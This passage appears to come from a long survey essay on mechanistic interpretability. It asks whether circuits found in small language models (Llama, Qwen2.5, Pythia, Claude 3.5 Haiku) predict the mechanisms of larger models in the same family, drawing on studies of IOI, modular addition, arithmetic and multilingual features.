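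Two models may work alike even if their DFA score is low. When Shao and colleagues applied DFA to GPT-2 small and medium, it recovered nothing on IOI, scoring 0.22 after training on the task and 0.25 without, while the direct method scored 1.42. Yet Merullo and colleagues had found the same kinds of head in both models. DFA may likewise be failing to detect circuits that the small Qwen models share with the larger ones.

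Even a high score only locates components, because DFA ranks heads and MLPs without showing how they connect or what each one does. W may also link a head in the small model to an MLP in the large one. Researchers would still have to trace the circuit in both Llama 3B and 8B to find out whether they use the same algorithm.

### Does shared lineage explain the Llama results?

DFA worked better for Llama than for Qwen2.5, even after the correction for chance. An obvious explanation is that Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the Qwen2.5 models are not known to have inherited weights from one another. If the small Llama models' components came from the 8B, a matrix that matches them to the 8B's components should be easier to learn.

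Shao and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that the scores for Qwen2.5 may be noisier or that its components may be organised differently. Noise is not a good explanation for the multiple-choice result. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a direct score of 1.07 on that task, so attribution patching identifies its important components well, but the scores of its components hardly predict those in the 3B model.

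One test would be to predict Llama 8B's circuits from a small model in another family, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B, instead of from Llama 1B. This is possible because DFA needs only a list of importance scores from the small model. If Qwen did equally well, inheritance would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also examine W. Llama 1B has half as many layers as the 8B and the same number of heads per layer, but its heads are half as wide. If inheritance matters, the largest entries of W should link heads in the 1B to the 8B heads from which Meta derived them. Checking this would require Meta to disclose which parts of the 8B it kept.

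### A critical head that changes layers in Qwen2.5

Size may also change which layers matter most in a model. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disabled attention heads in Qwen2.5 models while they completed simple facts such as "The capital of France is". The most important head was in layer 4 of the 0.5B model, but in layer 0, the first layer, of the 1.5B and 7B models. Disabling all attention in layer 0 lowered accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B and 93% in the 7B. On IOI, the most important head was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but the first layer of the other two, so a researcher using the 0.5B model as a guide would have started at the wrong end of the network.

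This change doesn't easily explain why DFA did badly on Qwen2.5. W can link any layer of one model to any layer of the other, so a change of position alone shouldn't make it fail. If the change were the cause, 1.5B should also predict 3B better than 0.5B does, assuming the 3B model resembles the models closest to it in size. It did on IOI (17% above chance, compared with 8%) but not on multiple choice.

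Venkatesh contrasts Qwen2.5 with Pythia, whose circuits seem to be spread over more heads. The table shows how many heads had to be disabled, starting with the most important, to remove 80% of performance. The test used only facts that models of every size in the family could recall. The last column is for random repeated sequences, which test induction heads.

| Model | IOI | Facts | Repeated sequences |
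|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 135 | More than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 50 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 93 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to Qwen2.5's use of *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Pythia doesn't use it. In the 1.5B Qwen model, 12 heads per layer share two sets, so disabling one set affects six heads at once. Part of the difference in the table therefore comes from what counts as one head, but six or seven heads are still far fewer than the 50 to 135 that Pythia needed for facts.

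The most important IOI head in Pythia is in layer 8 of 12 in the smallest model, layer 12 of 24 in the next and layer 16 of 32 in the largest. Relative to the depth of the network, it is two-thirds of the way through the smallest model and halfway through the other two, although Venkatesh describes the change as a shift to deeper layers.

The Qwen2.5 result has a more serious problem. Every later layer builds on the output of layer 0, so disabling attention there may damage the processing of any text. In both the 1.5B and the 7B model, the most important heads for facts and for IOI belong to the same group in layer 0 and share the same keys and values. The two tasks have little in common, so this overlap gives some reason to suspect general damage. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control, which did no harm, but that doesn't test whether the model can still process unrelated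 text without the layer 0 group.

The count for the 0.5B model is also unclear. Destroying the model's recall of facts took eight ablations according to the study's text, but only one according to its results table. If the correct count is eight, the circuit becomes more concentrated between 0.5B and 1.5B, as Venkatesh argues in calling the change a phase transition. If it is one, only the circuit's position changes.

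Some of the Pythia measurements are doubtful too. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues had found that the model relies on induction heads for IOI. The Pythia models' logit differences on IOI were only 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original study, so a small change was enough to count as 80% damage.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe as well as attention, and that a proper test would need models that differ only in attention. The prompts also differed, because the Qwen models received their facts as questions and answers. Grouped-query attention alone can't explain why the critical head changes layers across the three Qwen2.5 sizes, since they all use it.

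### Circuit sizes in Llama 1B and 8B

The Llama 3 models also use grouped-query attention, so they offer a partial check on Venkatesh's explanation. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) looked for circuits in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B by training masks directly on each model. The masks cover whole attention blocks and MLPs, single heads and single neurons. When a mask removes a component, it replaces the component's activation with the one from a similar prompt that has a different answer.

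| Task | Model | Heads kept | MLPs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 58 of 512 (11.3%) | 12 of 16 |
| IOI | Llama 3.1 8B | 92 of 1,024 (9.0%) | 23 of 32 |
| Gendered pronoun | Llama 3.2 1B | 32 of 512 (6.3%) | 10 of 16 |
| Gendered pronoun | Llama 3.1 8B | 56 of 1,024 (5.5%) | 19 of 32 |

On IOI, neither circuit contains heads from layer 0. In the 1B model, 56 of the circuit's 58 heads are in the second half of the network, and in the 8B model, 82 of the 92 are in layer 14 or later. Grouped-query attention alone therefore does not concentrate the critical heads in the first layer.

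The difference in methods could explain the disagreement. Venkatesh set a head's values to zero, whereas Haider and colleagues substituted activations, which leaves more general processing intact. If the first layer of Qwen2.5 does processing required for every prompt, zeroing would make it look critical for IOI, but substitution would not. Repeating the Qwen2.5 experiment with substituted activations would help settle whether the critical head really moves.

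The larger Llama model uses more heads for each task but a smaller share of its total, as the larger Pythia models did with their components. But on IOI, the 8B model kept a larger share of its MLP output neurons than the 1B model did (34.9% compared with 23.5%). Circuit size also depends on how strongly the training penalises large circuits. Haider and colleagues chose that penalty separately for each model and task, so small differences between 1B and 8B may reflect their choice. Chance is a less likely explanation, because they found much the same circuit in five runs of the 1B model with different random starts.

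Haider and colleagues also examined the late heads in Llama 1B and report that their roles mirror those in GPT-2 small. The match is looser than the names suggest, because the heads they call S-inhibitors directly lower the score of the repeated name, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small redirect the attention of the name movers. In that respect the Llama heads are more like the negative mover in GPT-2 medium. The study doesn't analyze what the late heads do in Llama 8B, so it compares the size and position of the two Llama circuits but not their algorithms.

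## Modular addition and arithmetic: when size changes the algorithm

For most tasks in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, researchers know roughly which components matter but not whether two sizes use the same algorithm. One reason to expect that they sometimes use different ones is that a small model has fewer and narrower layers than its flagship, and so fewer parameters in which to store skills. This is easiest to test on tasks whose possible algorithms people can write down in full, such as following a chain of links or adding hours on a clock face.

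### Depth: following a chain of links

A transformer moves information between positions once per layer, so a task takes more than one layer when one lookup depends on the result of another. Induction heads need two layers. In the first, a previous token head marks each position with the token before it. In the second, the induction head searches for a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token it finds there. The search can't happen in the first layer because the marks don't exist yet. According to *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), no one-layer network of practical size can perform this task.

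Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a longer version, in which the network repeats the lookup k times and starts each lookup where the last one ended. They construct a transformer that does this with

L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For k = 1 this gives the two layers of an ordinary induction head, and for k = 8 it gives five. Take the sequence

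H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A

The previous A has a B after it, the B before that has a C after it, and so on, until the eighth link leads to I. A network that followed one link per layer would need nine layers, counting the one that marks each position with the letter before it. Five are enough if the network doubles the distance each time:

1. Every position records the letter before it.
2. Every position finds its first link. The final A now points to B, B to C, C to D, and so on.
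3. Every position copies the pointer of the position it points to. The final A now points to C, and C points to E.
4. After another copy, A points to E, and E points to I.
5. After a last copy, A points to I.

Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. Four-layer models did well up to k = 4, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns resembled the pointers in the construction. The matching lower bound, that depth must grow in proportion to log k, applies only to fairly narrow networks and depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computers.

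Two models that can both do the task may therefore do it in different ways. A five-layer network has to use a shortcut such as doubling to get from A to I, while a nine-layer network could follow the links one at a time. If it did, an explanation of how the five-layer network works would be wrong for the nine-layer one.

An experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained simple networks to decide whether the number of ones among 16 bits is odd or even, and the training data also included easier examples with groups of four bits. With two hidden layers, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task, possibly by solving the four groups first and combining the results. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 still learned it, though more slowly. These networks had no second hidden layer in which to combine results,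 so they must have used another method, which the researchers did not trace.

Production models have many more layers than these networks. By the formula of Sanford and colleagues, the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B would be enough to follow 32,767 links. Even the six layers of DistilGPT-2, which lost the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, would be enough to follow 31, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain that loss. Processing real text leaves fewer layers free for following links, and a model with enough layers still has to learn the circuit during training.

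### Width: sharing directions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and activity in one feature then looks like weak activity in others. This is known as superposition. For n features of equal length, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least

(n − d) / ( d(n − 1) )

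Suppose that the 14B and 3B Ministral models, whose residual streams are 5,120 and 3,072 dimensions wide, each represent 100,000 features. The root-mean-square overlap between features is then at least 0.014 in the larger model and 0.018 in the smaller one, about 30% more. To match the larger model's 0.014, the smaller model would have to drop all but about 7,000 features. It therefore seems to lose much less by letting features overlap more than by dropping them, and a mechanism that tolerates a little more noise can stay the same.

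Tasks can also share components. In networks trained on two unrelated parity tasks, Michaud and colleagues tried to keep only the neurons that one task needed, but often found that the remaining network could still partly perform the other task. How entangled the tasks were depended heavily on the random initialization. This sharing makes circuits harder to find, but it doesn't show that a narrow network computes differently from a wide one. To test that, we need a task with two known algorithms.

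### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small networks learn at least two algorithms for it. Both begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle w·a. With 12 numbers in their usual order, w is 30°, so 10 sits at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1).

The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

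cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 10 and 3 this gives (0.87, 0.50), which is where 1 sits. Each candidate answer c then gets the logit

cos( w(a + b − c) )

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. For 10 and 3 the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15°. Every other pair that adds up to 1 has its average on the same line through the centre: 0 and 1 further out, 6 and 7 on the opposite side. The network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the average falls in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP, whereas the clock's multiplications are easier for attention. The logit becomes

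| cos( w(a − b)/2 ) | · cos( w(a + b − c) )

The extra factor makes the pizza less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle:

| Sum | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 4 + 10 = 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the numbers are exactly opposite, so their average is the centre of the circle and the pizza algorithm can't determine the sum. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings. The researchers trained their networks on sums modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite but some come close. A pizza network reached 100% accuracy with six circles, but when they restricted it to one, its accuracy fell to 32.8% and it failed completely at certain differences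 between a and b.

To find out what decides between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention. They replaced each matrix of attention weights M with

M′ = α·M + (1 − α)·J

where J gives every position the same weight. At α = 1 the network is an ordinary transformer, and at α = 0 it has no real attention. Among one-layer networks that used circles and reached 100% accuracy, those with a high α mostly learned the clock and those with a low α the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them.

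The boundary also moved with width, which Zhong and colleagues varied from 32 to 512 dimensions. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the clock, so for some values of α a narrow network learns the clock and a wide one learns the pizza. Both answer every test question correctly, so the narrow network has enough capacity for the task. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight remains a single number however wide the network is. This is good evidence that size can change the algorithm a network learns without changing its accuracy, but weaker evidence about production models, which leave attention at full strength and have to do much more than modular addition.

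Depth mattered too. By a strict test, about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those networks' algorithms unexplained.

Some of these differences disappear in a coarser description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. With 59 numbers and a frequency of 15, for example, a neuron that responds to one number also responds to those about four away. Combining several groups with different spacings leaves one answer. A researcher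 who studied a clock network would be right about this general strategy in a pizza network, but would not expect the pizza network to be least certain when adding numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### Composing permutations

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set with a suitable rule for combining any two of its members. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups. They concluded that the networks represent each member a as a matrix ρ(a), multiply the matrices, and score each candidate c by

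trace( ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹ )

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case. "A Toy Model of Universality" describes the evidence for universality as mixed. All the networks used this kind of algorithm, but a group has several possible sets of matrices, and which sets a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

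In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues disputed the earlier account of the algorithm. They analyzed networks trained to combine rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded that the neurons respond to *cosets*, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because neurons that respond to cosets also produce regular patterns in some of the matrices. Researchers can disagree about the algorithm even in a network with one hidden layer, so a claim that two language models share an algorithm needs careful tests.

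Networks of the same size can use different matrices, just as Pythia models of the same size can have heads in different positions. So if a small model and its flagship use different matrices, size is not necessarily the cause.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers disagree about how they do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, each implemented by a single MLP neuron. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. If a second neuron favoured numbers from 140 to 165 and a third favoured numbers ending in 8, only 158 would get support from all three.

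In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to explain most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. At every model size, disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same computation. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and described each number a by a line and four circles:

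a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line gives the number's rough size, and the circle with T = 10 gives its last digit. Together they form a kind of helix. Replacing a model's activations with values from this formula preserved most of the correct answer's score. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers to the end of the prompt, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

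Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not find the multiplication that would distinguish it from the pizza algorithm. A pizza network also produces a circle for a + b, but the circle is shrunk by the factor that depends on a − b. One could test for this by checking if the signal from the T = 10 circle weakens when the two numbers differ by about 5. They also found that the helix for a + b explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods at work.

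The two accounts overlap more than you would expect from their titles. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 follows one of the simple rules, and it could get the last digit from the T = 10 circle. Nikankin and colleagues object that circles are only part of the mechanism, since many neurons follow other kinds of rule. The accounts still differ on whether the neurons together carry out one procedure or only add up many separate guesses.

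Kantamneni and Tegmark's results don't show whether size changes the algorithm, because their three models are about the same size. They suggest that models of other sizes may learn different algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but their test would not necessarily detect a difference in how the larger model combined its rules.

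### Equal accuracy at 8 and 70 billion parameters

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3 8B and 70B more directly. Both models solved all of the study's three-digit additions and subtractions, so a difference in accuracy can't explain any internal difference. The researchers looked for MLP neurons that respond to one digit position and swapped their activations between problems. For example, they replaced the activations of the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If separate neurons handle each digit, the answer should change to 573.

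Both models showed this pattern, which suggests that they work out the digits separately. The table gives the share of problems on which the swap changed the answer as predicted.

| Digit swapped | Addition, 8B | Addition, 70B | Subtraction, 8B | Subtraction, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 24% | 49% | 20.5% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 19.5% | 7.5% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51% | 10.5% |

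The effects in the 70B model are less than half as large as in the 8B model. The 70B model may spread the same work over more neurons, as larger models seem to do for IOI, or the selection method may have missed more of the relevant neurons. Either way, the 8B model is a good guide to the type of mechanism in the 70B model, but not to how easily an intervention will change the 70B model's answer.

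Most of these problems avoid carrying, where one digit depends on another. In a separate test on the 8B model alone, Baeumel and colleagues swapped in units neurons from a sum with a carry. The units digit changed, but the tens digit mostly did not go up by one, so some other mechanism must handle carries. We don't know whether the 70B model uses the same one.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compared six models on language tasks, ranging from GPT-2 small to members of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. It looked for each task's core, the smallest part of the activations that is necessary and sufficient for the task. For subject–verb agreement, the core was a single direction that matched across the models. For indirect object identification, every model passed the computation through two small sets of directions, and the link between them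 transferred from one family to another. This supports using proxies for simple tasks, although models that share a core can still use different heads to compute it. Unrelated models also share these cores, so shared training does not explain them.

Every model in the arithmetic studies has at least 6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the smallest production models, such as Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 2 2B, where a lack of capacity is most likely to matter.

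### Skill order: why a small model might know part of what the flagship knows

Limited capacity can also be an argument in favour of proxies. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat what a network knows as a list of separate skills, or *quanta*, ordered by how often they help to predict text. They assume that the k-th skill is useful in a share of predictions

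p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

and that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters then learns roughly the first N/C skills, and its loss falls towards a minimum in proportion to N^−α. If this is right, the small model's skills are the first part of the flagship's list, and the flagship has every skill that a researcher could find in the small model.

Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from six Pythia models. Suppose that a small model has learned 1,000 skills and its flagship, with ten times the parameters, has learned 10,000. Under the formula, the small model's skills cover about 46% of predictions and the flagship's about 56%. The 9,000 extra skills are so rarely useful that together they matter in only about 9% of predictions.

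The model worked reasonably well on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, where networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The order was less regular when the researchers varied the number of parameters than when they varied the amount of data, perhaps because a network's random starting weights influence which skills it learns. On real text, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.

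Later work has questioned some details of the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a version in which parameters and unique text together limit the number of skills. Under that version, if a flagship and its smaller siblings were trained on the same limited text, the flagship would have fewer skills that the smaller models lack.

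When small models serve as proxies for flagships, the main weakness is that loss shows whether a network has a skill but not how the network performs it. Clock and pizza networks do modular addition with different algorithms, but the quantization model would count this as the same skill. Skills may also build on one another, as in the parity experiments of *On the creation of narrow AI*, so a flagship might replace a simple rule with a better one that a small model never learns.

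Arithmetic provides some evidence against such replacement. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found simple rules at the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. The rules that lasted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of all the rules' contribution at earlier checkpoints. The model kept adding rules but did not switch to a different mechanism. However, this result concerns more training rather than more parameters, so a larger model could still switch.

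### Which tasks are too hard for small production models

One reply to the capacity argument is that small production models, with a billion parameters or more, have plenty of room for common tasks. Pythia-160M already has a working IOI circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how many components it takes to account for a single prediction in twelve models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest model had 56 times as many parameters as the smallest, but circuit size varied by a factor of only 10.6. Three models with about a billion parameters ranged from 76 to 208 components, so models of the same size also differ considerably. If a prediction takes up a small and shrinking part of the network, a flagship has no obvious need for a different algorithm. (It may still learn one, as the wider networks did in modular addition.)

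This reply is weakest for long chains of inference. A small model may have too few layers to work through a chain before it has to produce the next token, but it can compensate by writing out intermediate steps. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to follow k links, unless it is very wide. A flagship might do several of the steps that a small model writes out internally, without writing them. Both models could reach the right answer, but studying the small model's circuits would show only how it takes one step at a time.

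Rare knowledge is another exception, because a small model that has not learned a fact can sometimes guess it. Suppose the small model answers questions about a country's capital with its largest city, while the flagship has memorized the capitals. Both would answer correctly for France and Japan, but they would use different circuits. A question about Australia would reveal the difference, because the small model would answer Sydney.

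The last exception is an ability that only the flagship has. The small model's scores usually show that it lacks the ability, but they may not if a shortcut gets part of the task right, as copying repeated labels did for the 1B version of OLMo 2. The test questions then have to include cases where the shortcut fails.

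## Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude models

The most detailed published circuit tracing of a production model is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku's lineage is unknown, so most of the evidence on whether the larger Claude models share its mechanisms comes from comparing Haiku with a smaller model and from research on open models.

### How Haiku names the capital of Texas

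Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Haiku could have memorised this answer, or it could work out the state first and then its capital. The researchers computed an attribution graph, grouped features with related meanings, and looked at which groups promoted which. The graph contains three routes to the answer:

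- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin".
- "Capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, and this group also promotes "Austin".
- "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

The first two routes together amount to two-step reasoning, and the third is a shortcut.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph's claims by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas,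 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step on this prompt. A larger Claude model would presumably also answer "Austin", but it could rely on the three routes to different degrees. With more capacity, it might have memorised more pairs such as Dallas and Austin, and so might depend more on the shortcut. Swapping Texas for California in the larger model would test this, because a model that relied mainly on the shortcut would probably still answer "Austin".

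Size could also affect how many reasoning steps a model can take before it outputs a token. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier research in which two-step recall failed because the second step came too late in the network, in layers that lacked the mechanism for it. A flagship with more layers might have this problem less often. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how many steps are possible and whether the number changes with scale.

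### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses an approximate path and an exact one. In the approximate path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95. The researchers could describe these features more precisely than most because they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

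The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. Suppose that the two numbers a and b make separate contributions to a feature's input h:

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Suppose its input is the sum of a separate contribution from each digit, and it is active whenever that input is positive. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together contain the same four contributions as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active on a pair that does not add up to 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the digits and their sum.

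This argument holds for a model of any size, so it is a reason to expect lookup features in larger Claude models too. But it assumes fixed attention patterns, and a network that multiplies its inputs through attention, as in the clock algorithm, could work without a lookup table.

Interventions mostly confirmed that Haiku divides the work between the two paths, but this description doesn't predict every answer. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final digit of 36, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for the final digit of 59, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

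Haiku also uses the lookup feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, but the graph shows no such procedure. A larger Claude model's explanation of its arithmetic would therefore be poor evidence that it adds the way Haiku does.

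### Addition in a smaller model

Ameisen and colleagues also traced addition in their 18-layer research model. It has similar families of features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its features are less precise.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the addition prompts | 98.6% | 100% |
| Features in the largest replacement model | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used to train it | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
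| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average number of active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imprecise features may explain the small model's lower accuracy. A poor replacement model is unlikely to be the cause of the imprecision, because the reconstruction error is lower for the small model than for Haiku. The small model also depends more on the prompt's wording. It adds much better when the prompt starts with "calc:", a prefix Haiku doesn't need.

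For addition, the small model would have been a good guide to Haiku's general method but not to its precision. This gives some reason to expect Haiku's method to carry over to a larger Claude model. But the comparison covers only one kind of task, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how the two models are related. The research model also had no post-training, so it provides no evidence on whether mechanisms that develop at that stage are similar across sizes. In Haiku, for example, Lindsey and colleagues found general features for harmful requests that fine-tuning seems to have assembled from more specific concepts learned in pretraining.

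### Success on one prompt in four

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and they stress that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe the cases as existence proofs that particular mechanisms operate in certain contexts, and they suspect, but can't guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate in others.

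Comparing how two models handle a prompt requires tracing to succeed in both. Suppose tracing worked on a quarter of prompts in a larger Claude model, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If success in one model were independent of success in the other, researchers could compare the two on only one prompt in sixteen. The real share would probably be higher, because some prompts are easy to trace in any model, but it could not exceed a quarter. The models may also be most alike on those easy prompts, so a comparison based on them could overstate their similarity.

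A missing feature is also hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes activates features for possible rhymes before it starts the second line. After a first line ending in "grab it", for instance, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku did not plan or the replacement model had no feature for the planned word. The same doubt would arise if a step found in Haiku were missing from a flagship's graph. The doubt could be greater for the flagship, since the table shows a higher reconstruction error for Haiku than for the smaller model, despite three times as many features.

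### Features shared between languages

Besides addition, Anthropic has compared how much Haiku and a smaller model each reuse features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three circuits share many features, including some for smallness and some for opposites, while other features represent the language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They had to make the synonym features six times as active as on the English prompt.

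They then measured sharing on paragraphs about many topics, each translated into the other languages. If A is the set of features in a layer that are active anywhere in a paragraph, and B is the corresponding set for its translation, then

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The baseline was the same overlap measured for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were more often shared. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model.

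This is a difference of degree. Both models have some features that work across languages, so a researcher who asked only whether such features exist would get the same answer from either. The smaller model would mislead someone who needed to know how much of the computation is shared. Suppose that a developer wants to suppress a concept in Haiku using features found in English text. If 15% of the relevant features in the small model were shared with Chinese, against 35% in Haiku, tests on the small model would underestimate how much of the effect carries over. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

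A larger Claude model might likewise share more features between languages than Haiku does. But two models don't establish a trend, and the proportion of shared features can't keep doubling. Size may also not be the only cause, since a model trained on less Chinese text might share fewer features between English and Chinese whatever its size.

Dictionary size could also affect the result. Ameisen and colleagues found that features become more specific as the dictionary grows, which would tend to reduce the overlap. If Haiku's dictionary was larger here, as it was for addition, the true difference may be greater than the measured one.

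English also remains something of a default in Haiku. The shared features for "large" have stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether models trained on a more even mix of languages also have such a default, which would be worth checking before assuming that a larger Claude model does.

### Research inside larger Claude models

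Anthropic has also studied larger models, but mostly with other methods. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model of its family. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, all from one layer in the middle of the network. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The study didn't include the same analysis of Claude 3 Haiku. Its results also can't be compared directly with the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because features from a single layer don't show how the model computes them or what later layers do with them.

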